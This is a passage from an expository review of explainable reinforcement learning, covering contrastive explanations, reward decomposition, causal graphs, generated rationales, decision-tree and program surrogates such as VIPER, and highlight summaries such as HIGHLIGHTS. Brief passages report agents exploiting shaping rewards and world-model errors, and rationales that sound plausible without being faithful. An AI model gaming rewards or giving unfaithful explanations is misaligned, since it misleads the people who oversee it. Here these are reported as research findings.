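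The answers also included irrelevant conditions and left out relevant ones. Asked when the drone rescues the victim, the program answered that it does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground vehicle either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue, and the answer omits that the drone needs a ground vehicle to help. Boggess and colleagues fixed this by specifying in advance which agents and predicates matter for each task.

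Hayes and Shah did not test their explanations on people, but Boggess and colleagues gave explanations to 116 people and asked them questions about what the rescue robots would do. With the plain adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method, people got 2.3 out of 6 right on average, and with the filtered version they got 5.2. Nobody answered without an explanation, so the result shows that filtering helps, but not whether the plain explanations were better or worse than none.

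Filtering has limits too. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers teams whose members act independently. In the largest version of each of four tasks, an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method produced 20 to 267 conditions for a "when" question. The new method produced 11 to 24 in three of the tasks. In the fourth, a simulated warehouse, it produced 153, all of them things that "may" have to happen first.

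### "Why this route and not mine?"

Van der Waa and colleagues wanted to answer a user who has a different plan in mind. To compare the two plans, they first turn the user's route into a policy that a program can run. They do this by adding a bonus to the learned Q-values:

Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

Here Q_t holds the agent's learned values, Q_I is a bonus for the actions the user asked about, and Q_f gives the alternative policy (f for "foil", the usual term for the rejected option in a contrastive question). At the robot's start, north is worth 0.50 more than east, so a bonus above 0.50 makes the robot go east. On the wet floor it needs no bonus, because east is already its best action.

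The bonus fades with distance d from the current state. Its weight is exp(−(d/σ)²), where the designer chooses σ, so it falls to 37% at a distance of σ and 2% at 2σ. The simulated agent therefore follows the user's plan for a while and then returns to its learned policy. Van der Waa and colleagues used a bonus instead of forcing the agent to obey so that it could deviate from the plan where doing so brings more reward in the long run.

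The program then runs both policies forward in a model of the environment. It translates the states and actions into concepts such as "next to a forest" and outcomes such as "in a trap". The designer marks each outcome as good or bad. Finally, the program removes what the two runs share and puts the rest into a template. For the robot, we hope for an explanation like "your way is shorter, but I might fall into the trap".

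The robot's user might not get that answer, because the program obtains a single run by following the most likely transition at every step. Crossing the wet floor succeeds four times in five, so the simulated robot always crosses it without falling into the trap. The comparison would then show two routes to the same goal, one much shorter than the other, and the robot's choice would look foolish. To avoid this, either the program must track the probabilities of all possible runs, an alternative the paper mentions, or the translation step must also report unlikely outcomes.

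In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for their grid with the monster, and asked which helped them more to understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of the next action, and they wanted plenty of information. The preference for more information is somewhat at odds with the method, which compares two policies partly to keep explanations short. The preference for explanations of the whole strategy may not carry over to harder tasks, since the best next move in this grid was usually obvious, as the researchers acknowledge. The survey measured only which explanations people preferred, so it can't show whether they understood the agent any better.

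### Splitting the reward

A simulation requires a model. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, found a way for a model-free learner to keep some of the missing information, by changing what it learns in the first place. When a reward is the sum of several parts, the learner normally sees only the total. In reward decomposition it receives the parts separately and learns a Q-value for each part c:

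Q(s,a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s,a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so the reward is split only for the explanation. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) had already used the idea for programs in which the programmer leaves some decisions to RL. Programmers labelled the types of reward in the code, and the explanations used those labels.

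Suppose an agent chooses action A over action B, and these are its Q-values:

| | Goal | Fuel | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 9 | −1 | −6 | 2 |
| A minus B | −1 | −1 | +5 | +3 |

An ordinary Q-learner would have only the totals, 5 and 2. The bottom row shows that B is slightly better for reaching the goal and for saving fuel, but that the agent expects to lose much more from crashes if it picks B.

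With eight or ten types of reward, a full list of differences would be tiring to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of A's advantages that outweighs all of B's. Khan's group had used a stricter version of this idea for planners. Here B's advantages total 1 + 1 = 2. The crash term contributes 5, so it justifies A by itself. If it had contributed only 1.5, the program would have added A's next-largest advantage, and so on until the sum exceeded 2. The program also reports the fewest of A's disadvantages that make all of the listed advantages necessary. Here one is enough, either goal or fuel.

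The method explains the robot's detour well. If the designer separates the goal from the trap, the learner gets the same breakdown as the occupancy frequencies gave. North is 1.30 worse for the goal and 1.80 better for the trap, so the explanation consists of the trap alone. This is the answer the person wanted, and this time the agent provides it without ever having had a model of the building.

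Learning the parts correctly takes some care. An earlier algorithm called HRA updated every part as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that part. In one of the test grids, an agent trained in this way stood next to a treasure and kept driving into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the run. The value for gold assumed that the agent would fetch the gold next, and the value for treasure assumed that it would fetch the treasure next, so another bump into the wall appeared to lead to both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action a⁺ with the best total in the next state, and use it for all the parts:

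Q꜀(s,a) ← Q꜀(s,a) + η [ r꜀ + γ Q꜀(s′,a⁺) − Q꜀(s,a) ]

They proved that with a table of Q-values, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, every part converges to its correct value.

They then examined agents that land a simulated spacecraft, with the reward split into eight parts. Close to the ground, the agent fired its main engine because of the rewards for speed and distance from the landing pad, which designers had added to make learning easier. Crashing hardly affected its decisions, though one would expect it to matter most there. A developer would want to know this, because an agent can collect such extra rewards without doing what they are meant to encourage. In an HRA agent, they found large positive values for a type of reward that was always negative, and traced the error to the software that adjusted the network's weights.

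Experts made these discoveries about their own agents, and the paper names RL experts as its first audience. At the time, the researchers were running a separate study with laypeople, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). Developers have remained an important audience. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan and colleagues, 2022) extends the technique to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms to help designers find out why training has gone wrong.

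The quality of the explanation depends on how well the reward is split, and someone has to choose the split before training begins. A game that rewards only winning has no obvious parts to separate. The values also don't show how an outcome would come about. A crash value of −6 could mean a small chance of a terrible crash or a large chance of a minor one, and the user can't tell what the agent would crash into.

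### "What is that supposed to achieve?"

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) wanted to supply the missing steps between an action and its reward. They drew on a prominent psychological theory that people understand events through cause and effect, and on a 2009 study in which users of computer systems most often wanted "why" and "why not" explanations.

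Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. The explanations rely on an action influence graph, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that affect each other, and each arrow carries the name of an action. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots. When the agent trains soldiers, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of its army. The army in turn affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys, which is what brings rewards. The method has four steps:

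1. A person draws the graph.
2. While the agent trains, the program records its experience and fits an equation for each effect, such as the size of the army given the numbers of depots and barracks.
3. To answer "why?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports the first and last links and leaves out the middle of a long chain.
4. To answer "why not?", it uses the equations to work out the conditions that would favour the other action, and reports what is different.

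In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The answer is that building a supply depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This answer is based on a comparison between the one depot the agent had and the three it would have had in the conditions that favour barracks. It leaves out both numbers, although "you have one depot and need three" would probably be more useful to a player than "more desirable".

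Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, split into four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing, and those who received explanations could pick "why" or "why not" questions from a menu. They all then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction.

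| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 8.53 |
| Which variables an action affects, in the style of Khan's first template | 8.97 |
| Causal explanations, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Causal explanations, simpler version | 10.90 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful about the agent's next move. People given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than people given none (p = 0.006) and people given Khan-style ones (p = 0.034). People given the detailed version did not do significantly better than either group. This is stronger evidence than a survey of preferences because people had to apply what they had learned to clips they had not seen.

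People given causal explanations predicted the agent's behavior better, but they didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups either, and the researchers suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning about the agent and how much from learning about StarCraft. Like Davoodi and Komeili's graph, the action influence graph describes the environment and not a particular agent. Madumal and colleagues did test whether their equations could predict an agent's next action, assuming it takes the action with the biggest effect. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft, up to 86% in a pole-balancing task, and at most 72% for a spacecraft lander. They were right only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged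 walker, whose continuous movements the method can't handle accurately.

The researchers acknowledge that drawing the graph by hand is a weakness. They argue that stating which variables affect which is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the data can reveal mistakes in the graph. Their argument is reasonable for nine variables whose relations any StarCraft player knows, but for an agent that sees only pixels, somebody would first have to decide what the variables are.

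### What would a player have said?

In *Rationalization* (2017), Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison and their colleagues at Georgia Tech learned explanations from people instead of using graphs and predicates. They worked with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping from log to log. They asked 12 people to think aloud as they played, and collected 225 actions, each paired with a remark. That was far too few to train a neural network, so they turned the remarks into a grammar that could generate many more sentences of the same kind. They then trained a network of a type used for translating between languages to turn a move, along with the screens before and after it, into a sentence.

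On test cases, the sentences matched the right rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. The researchers also showed 53 people videos of three robots that behaved identically. One robot gave generated reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, which one participant said "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers.

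The sentences may not be true of the agent. The network learns what a human player might say about a move, without access to the agent's Q-values or rewards. If two agents make the same move on the same screen for different reasons, it produces the same sentence for both. An explainer given only the floor plan and the move could not tell whether the robot was avoiding a trap or seeking a bigger reward. Milani and colleagues warn against explanations that are plausible but not valid, because they can increase people's trust in an agent without giving them any grounds for it.

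Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationalisation need not reflect how the agent reached its decision. They defend rationalisations on three grounds. First, people often don't have full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and make up plausible ones when asked, yet others still find those reasons informative. Second, laypeople can understand a rationalisation without training. Third, a program can produce one quickly enough to be useful while a person and a robot work together. They recommend adding other methods when somebody needs an accurate explanation.

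The last two points are good arguments for using plain language, but not for leaving out the agent's reasons. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. When a friend makes up a reason for crossing the street, we can usually still predict what the friend will do next because we have similar bodies and goals. An RL agent may have neither, and the paper notes that such agents do not learn to play Frogger the way people do.

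In a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) found that people can prefer explanations based on more of the board than an agent needs to play well. They collected more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players and no longer needed the artificial grammar. They trained two versions of the explainer. One received a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, because a Q-learning agent had learned to play well from a limited view. The other received the whole board. In the first of two studies, 128 people rated both kinds of explanation well above remarks picked at random from the players' explanations. In the second, 65 people compared the two versions. Asked which made them more confident in the agent's ability, 48 chose the whole-board version and 15 the other.

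The more popular explanations could therefore mention trucks and logs that an agent with a limited view could not see. Here the moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no agent to misrepresent. The studies show what kind of explanation people like, but not whether such explanations help anyone understand a learned policy.

By then the researchers had replaced the word "rationalization" with "rationale", partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses. They defined a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think. Ehsan and Riedl's *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) fairly describes the first phase of the work as proof that generating such sentences was technically possible.

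### Whose words, and whose questions?

All these methods need concepts that people have named, and usually a programmer named them. In Hayes and Shah's method a programmer writes the predicates, in van der Waa's a designer chooses the outcomes, and somebody has to label the types of reward and draw the causal graph. Only Ehsan's group took the words from people who were not building the system.

The choice of words matters even when every explanation is correct. Suppose the robot's programmer had not named the wet floor. If a user asked when the robot goes east, the program would answer "when I am in the north row and not in the east column, or when I am in neither the west nor the east column". This describes the same squares as before, but a reader would not learn from it that one of them is dangerous. An agent that has learned from pixels may also respond to something that has no name.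 The program would then have to describe the agent's behaviour with the nearest combination of predicates it has, however clumsy.

The methods also need a question to answer, and the researchers usually chose it. Madumal's participants could pick questions from a menu, and the researchers had generated the explanations beforehand. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), Boggess, Kraus and Feng likewise selected the questions in advance, so that different participants would see the same explanations. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it leaves out the step in which a puzzled person works out what to ask. Milani and colleagues want researchers to define clearly which questions a method can answer, so that users don't, for example, mistake a correlation for a cause.

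Clear labels would help a user who already has a question. But a user who has only watched the robot set off from the start has no reason to ask what it does on the wet floor. They would find out only if they happened to ask when it goes east.

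## How can a whole policy be shown to a person?

Anyone who could see the robot's whole policy would learn what it does on the wet floor without having to think of the right question. A table is enough to show a policy for seven squares, but most policies would need a table with far too many rows to read. Some of the first XRL researchers therefore wrote the policy in a shorter form, as a few rules, a formula, a program or a tree. Others kept the policy as it was and showed people how it acts in a few situations.

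### Rules and formulas for turbines

In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2016), Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, a group based at Siemens, wanted policies for plants such as gas and wind turbines. They expected plant experts to accept a controller more readily if they could understand it. Because it would be unsafe to let an untrained agent experiment on a turbine, the group trained neural networks on recorded data to predict what the system does next, and tested candidate policies in this "world model".

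Their policies consist of fuzzy rules. Each rule describes a typical state and recommends an action, and it counts for more the closer the current state is to the typical one. The agent's action is a weighted average, which the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1:

π(s) = tanh(α · Σ mᵢoᵢ / Σ mᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the action that rule i outputs, mᵢ is the rule's weight in the current state, and α controls how sharply the policy switches. If one rule outputs −1 with a weight of 0.9 and another outputs 1 with a weight of 0.3, the weighted average is −0.5. With α = 2, the action is −0.76.

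Two rules were enough to drive an underpowered car up a hill or balance a pole, and four could swing a pole upright. An established neural method never learned the swing-up task from the same data. But the four swing-up rules contain 37 adjustable numbers, and people have to read them from plots of overlapping bell curves. The researchers who designed the method reported that they could understand their car policy's outputs "with some time for consideration", but they didn't ask anybody else.

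The group then turned to formulas. Maes and colleagues had listed every short formula, but this becomes impossible as formulas get longer. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, instead started with random formulas, then scored them in the world model and swapped parts between the best ones for 1,000 generations. They measured complexity by giving each symbol a weight, such as 1 for a variable, 2 for a division and 5 for an "if". Plant experts can adjust the weights to match what they find readable.

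The simplest policy for the car has a complexity of 1. It sets the force equal to the velocity, so the car always pushes in the direction it is already moving. This gets it up the hill, though more slowly than the best policies. The hardest task was a simulated plant with noise and delayed effects, where formulas with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed a neural policy with a complexity of 43,617. Hein and colleagues concluded that the neural policy had exploited errors in the world model, which simple formulas have less freedom to do.

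A person still had to choose the relevant variables for the fuzzy rules. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018) removed that step in *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* by using genetic programming to build the rules as well.

### A program that drives a racing car

A program can express more than a short formula can and still be readable, at least to programmers. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), a designer writes a "sketch", a grammar that limits the program's form. For a car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers, which are standard engineering formulas that correct an error according to its current size, its recent sum and how fast it is changing.

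A search then filled in the conditions and the numbers, guided by a neural policy that had already learned to drive. One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator. If the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise it is 0.40. In both cases the program calculates

3.97 × error + 0.01 × sum of recent errors + 48.79 × latest drop in engine speed

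where the error is the target minus the current engine speed. The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors.

| | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| Lap time, harder track | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Variation in steering, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Unfamiliar tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The program was 13% slower than the neural policy on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but it steered more smoothly and finished tracks where the neural policy crashed. Verma and colleagues also proved some properties of their programs. For instance, if the engine speed has hardly changed over the last few readings, the accelerator setting can't jump by 0.49 or more.

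They did not test whether people could read the programs, and wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". Most people could understand "go faster in the middle of the track", but few besides control engineers would know what the 48.79 does.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, leads to an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a neural policy, called the "teacher".

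The obvious approach is to record the teacher at work and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree makes small mistakes, and these lead to states that the teacher never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by letting the imitator act and asking the teacher what it would have done. VIPER adds a weight for each state:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
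2. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would take, and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), which is the teacher's value for the state minus the Q-value of the worst action.
4. Train a new tree on this set with a standard algorithm, and return to the first step.
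5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Suppose there are two actions, with Q-values of 10 and 9.8 in one state and 10 and −5 in another. The teacher chooses the first action in both states, but the weights are 0.2 and 15, so VIPER picks the second state 75 times as often. A small tree can't copy the teacher in every state, and the weights make it more likely to be right where a mistake could lose a lot of reward.

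The same weights reduce the fidelity of "go clockwise round the pillar", the surrogate that matched the robot's policy on six of seven squares, from 86% to 34%. This is because the wet floor has a weight of 6 − (−10) = 16, while the other squares have weights between 0.59 and 1.90. But VIPER only weights states that turn up in the data. If every run begins at the start and neither the robot nor the tree ever goes east from there, the wet floor won't be among them.

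| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. For Atari Pong, DAGGER without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. The Pong tree had an easier input than its teacher. It received a few numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball, while the teacher worked from the pixels.

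### Proving things about a tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a computer can check them, not for their readability. In toy Pong, the player bounces a ball off a paddle at the bottom of the screen and loses if the paddle misses the ball. They translated the rules of the game and the 31-node tree into one logical formula, then used a solver to check whether any starting position led to a miss. It found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Adding a question at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

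They could not do this for Atari Pong because they had no model of the game. Instead, they measured how far the inputs could change in five states before the tree's action changed, which took under 3 seconds per state. A checker for neural networks, run on a comparable network, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. For the pole, they used a simplified version of the physics to prove that it stays up for the first ten steps.

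A proof like this shows a safety inspector that the paddle never misses from any of the starting positions covered, including those nobody would think to ask about. Reading the policy may not reveal this. But the proof doesn't show why the paddle moves as it does, and somebody has to know which property to check.

### Does the tree explain the network or replace it?

The missed ball in toy Pong was the tree's mistake. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not make it, though they couldn't rule out other flaws in the network. Anyone using the tree to explain the network would have warned users about a fault the network didn't have. The proof that the repaired tree never loses also doesn't apply to the network, which might lose.

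It therefore matters whether the tree or the network controls the agent. If the owner replaces the network with the tree, the tree's fidelity to the network no longer matters. The tree only has to perform well, and it describes the agent's behavior exactly because it is now the agent's policy. Verma and colleagues say that they are replacing the neural policy. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree misdescribes the agent wherever the two disagree.

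VIPER is better suited to replacing a policy with a decision tree than to explaining the policy. It gives little weight to a state where two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9.8, so the tree may well choose a different action there than the original policy does. If it does, the score hardly changes, but a user who consults the tree to learn what the original policy does in that state will get the wrong answer. The user can't tell from the score how often this happens.

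Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show that an imitator can agree with its teacher more often, and so count as the more faithful surrogate by the usual measure, yet be a worse replacement. The best prize lies below a square near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns down at the square above the best prize. An imitator that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except on that square but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

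A readable replacement for a neural policy doesn't necessarily have to be learned from one. Hein and colleagues compared their formulas with others that the same genetic search had fitted to a neural policy's actions. The imitations were almost as good at driving the car up the hill, clearly worse at balancing the pole, and useless in the simulated plant. But Verma and colleagues' search did worse without a neural policy to guide it. It produced a program that took twice as long to complete the easier track, and none that could complete the harder one.

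The difference may come from how the two groups collected their data. Hein's group fitted its imitations to states that the neural policy had visited, and didn't collect more data afterwards. When Verma's group also skipped repeated data collection, none of its programs could finish a lap. Both results are consistent with imitation failing mainly in states that the teacher never reaches, though nobody tested this on the plant.

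### When does a tree stop being readable?

The 769-node tree for Atari Pong contains 384 questions, and the tree for the running robot contains 4,878. To explain a single move in Pong, a person only has to follow one path, which may take about a dozen questions. The tree is therefore manageable as a local explanation but hopeless as a global one, because nobody can keep 384 questions in mind and say what the player generally does.

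*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It calls VIPER's trees explainable because one can always find the rules that led to an action, but says deep trees are not interpretable, since people can't do the computation themselves. It also points out that recent methods for games often rely on a neural network to find the objects on the screen. A person may then be able to read the tree but not see how the network identifies an object such as a ghost.

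VIPER has nevertheless become a standard tool for making policies interpretable. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to teams of agents, describes it as popular. Researchers have also tried state machines and sets of logical clauses. They have also trained trees directly by adjusting them gradually, as neural networks are trained. Saulières reports that these trees performed well compared with a simple neural network and that a user study found them more interpretable.

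Many recent papers still infer readability from the form or size of a policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from trees that imitate neural policies and measures interpretability by how small the trees are. It states that experiments with people have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. It cites two works for this, by Freitas and Lipton, but both are general discussions of interpretability in machine learning rather than experiments on policies.

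A short formula isn't always readable, as with the six-symbol one for balancing a bicycle. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives linear formulas as surrogates for Atari agents. One for Ms. Pac-Man has only eight terms after the constant and begins 7.37 + 0.000277x₂ − 0.000194x₄ − 0.0083x₅. Few people could work out a move from that, even with a list of what each x stands for.

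*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) does better because its variables have meanings. Its policies are programs that decide which job a factory should process next. One rule chooses the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. The paper interprets the rule as favouring big jobs when many operations are available and their durations are similar. It then optionally uses a large language model to explain the program in plain language, which suggests that some users would find even this program hard to read. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

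In *ReShap* (2026), participants used a decision tree to answer four questions and rated their trust, and the researchers timed them. The first question sets feature 2 to 6909.615, feature 4 to 2007.798 and feature 12 to 15111.683. This tests whether people can follow numbers through a tree. They could get every answer right without knowing what feature 12 is or why it should affect the agent's choice.

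The same paper shows that high fidelity can mean little. It measures how often three kinds of surrogate agree with the original policies, but leaves out one kind for two Atari agents because the recordings of their play contained only a single action. A surrogate that always chose that action would match those recordings perfectly.

### Picking the moments that matter

People can watch a policy in action even if it is too complicated to write down, but most of what an agent does is uninteresting. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) described summarising an agent's strategy for its users as a problem that existing methods did not address. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposed an algorithm that selects important moments from the agent's behaviour to show to people.

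The algorithm lets the trained agent play many games and scores the importance of every state it meets:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

HIGHLIGHTS keeps the states with the highest importance scores and shows each as a short clip, so that viewers can see what led up to it and what happened next. A state's importance is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values, so a state with Q-values of 10 and 9.8 scores 0.2, and one with 10 and −5 scores 15. For a greedy policy, V(s) is the highest Q-value, so this formula is identical to the one VIPER uses to choose examples for a tree.

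Other researchers measure importance differently. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adopts a later variant of HIGHLIGHTS that compares the best action with the second best. With only two actions, all three measures rank states in the same order, but with four they can disagree:

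| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10, −5 | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10, −5, −5, −5 | 15 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 10, 10, 10, −5 | 15 | 3.75 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent only has to avoid one terrible action. HIGHLIGHTS gives this state the same importance as the one above it, where only one action is good. Amir and Amir acknowledge that when there are many actions, an agent may never seriously consider the worst one, so that action's Q-value is a poor guide to how much the choice matters.

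### Choosing a Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, that averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Each summary had five clips of 40 steps and didn't show the score. Forty people saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose which should play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better one. Everyone saw three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play.

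People chose the better agent most often with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high as with the first clips and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if 60% chose correctly with random clips, 78% would do so with HIGHLIGHTS. When each pair of agents was analysed separately, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The first clips misled people who compared the weakest agent with the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early on.

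People's confidence did not follow their accuracy. For the pair where people were clearly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, they were no more confident. The researchers suspect that viewers judge a short summary to be sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

Choosing between agents is a realistic task, and the agents' scores determine the right answer. But people could choose correctly by noticing that one agent ate more ghosts, without having to predict what either agent would do in a new situation.

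### When to take the wheel

Huang and colleagues studied when a person should take control from a robot, a decision that requires more detailed knowledge. They argue that people need to know only what the robot does in critical states. A user who sees it act correctly in those states can leave it alone in similar ones. But if the robot's list of critical states leaves out one that looks critical to the user, the user should be ready to step in.

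The first experiment tested how people react to errors in a set of critical states, using made-up sets for a Pong player. The 72 participants were split into six groups. Five groups saw different sets, four of which contained an error, and the sixth was told only that the policy wins 95% of its games. People who saw the player make a wrong move trusted it significantly less than people who saw a correct set. Neither a missing critical state nor a superfluous one significantly affected trust. People who saw sets with those two errors took control slightly more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Almost half of the people who had seen a correct set still took control in critical states like the ones where the player had done well.

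The second experiment used two real policies for steering a car on a simulated motorway. The better one crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one also failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, sorted them into ten groups of similar states, and showed the most critical state of each group. Sixty people each saw both policies through either critical states, random states or a one-minute video.

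People who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not differ significantly in how often they took control from each policy. Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant. People who saw critical states also took control less often overall, from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as greater trust, but nobody drove in the experiment, so we can't tell whether it would have led to fewer crashes.

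### What a highlight reel leaves out

The measure of importance comes from the agent's own Q-values, so an agent that doesn't recognise a danger won't mark it as important. If a Pac-Man agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values beside a ghost may be much the same for every move, and its summary would be unlikely to include those moments. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness and suggest combining the judgments of several agents. Huang and colleagues hoped that users would take such an omission as a warning, but in their Pong experiment people failed to react to a missing state.

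The highest-scoring moments may also be rather dull. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried the measure in a Pac-Man game and found that it picked states right next to food or close to a ghost. The next move matters a lot there, but such states reveal little about the agent's plan. The robot in the building has the same problem. On its way from the start, its most important state is the last square before the goal, which scores 1.90. The wet floor scores 16, but a summary of these runs can't include it because the robot never goes there. To include it, somebody would have to start a few simulations in unusual places.

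Viewers may also mistake rare events for typical ones. A clip of a narrow escape doesn't show whether the agent has one in every game or in one game in a thousand, and some participants based their choice on a single incident. Amir and Amir want future summaries to convey how likely each situation is.

Finally, the top five moments may be five versions of the same one. Amir and Amir address this with a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Suppose the summary has room for three states and contains two narrow escapes, with scores of 15 and 14, and a power pill with a score of 5. The agent then makes another narrow escape, which scores 13. The basic algorithm would replace the pill, the lowest-scoring state, with the new escape. The variant compares the new escape only with the most similar state already in the summary. That state is an escape with a higher score, so the variant rejects the new one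 and keeps the pill.

In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse summaries helped with the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. The odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. Participants often mentioned a clip in which the weaker agent was eaten. There was no significant difference for the other two pairs. Diverse summaries can therefore include an agent's failures. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also called for showing failures, arguing that people need to understand an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities. But the summaries can only show states that the agent has visited.

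A user who wants to compare two agents may be better off with clips chosen for that purpose. *I Don't Think So* selects states in which the two agents would act differently, so users don't spend time on behavior the agents share. Summaries in words are a more recent alternative. *From Actions to Words* (2025) tests them on users and still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline.

### Outlines of a policy

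Some researchers sought explanations that show more than a few clips but less than a complete description. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that requiring a policy to be small restricts how an agent can learn. They leave the agent unchanged and draw a graph of its behaviour. Each node represents a group of similar states, and each arrow shows how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. Their method first groups states by the action the agent takes, then splits any group in which some feature makes a large difference to the expected return.

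The designer decides how large a difference in expected return must be to put squares in separate nodes when the robot takes the same action in them. The robot goes east from two squares in the north row, where the expected return averages 7.70, and from the wet floor, where it is 6. With a strict threshold, the wet floor gets its own node, and with a loose one, it is grouped with the other two as "squares where the robot goes east".

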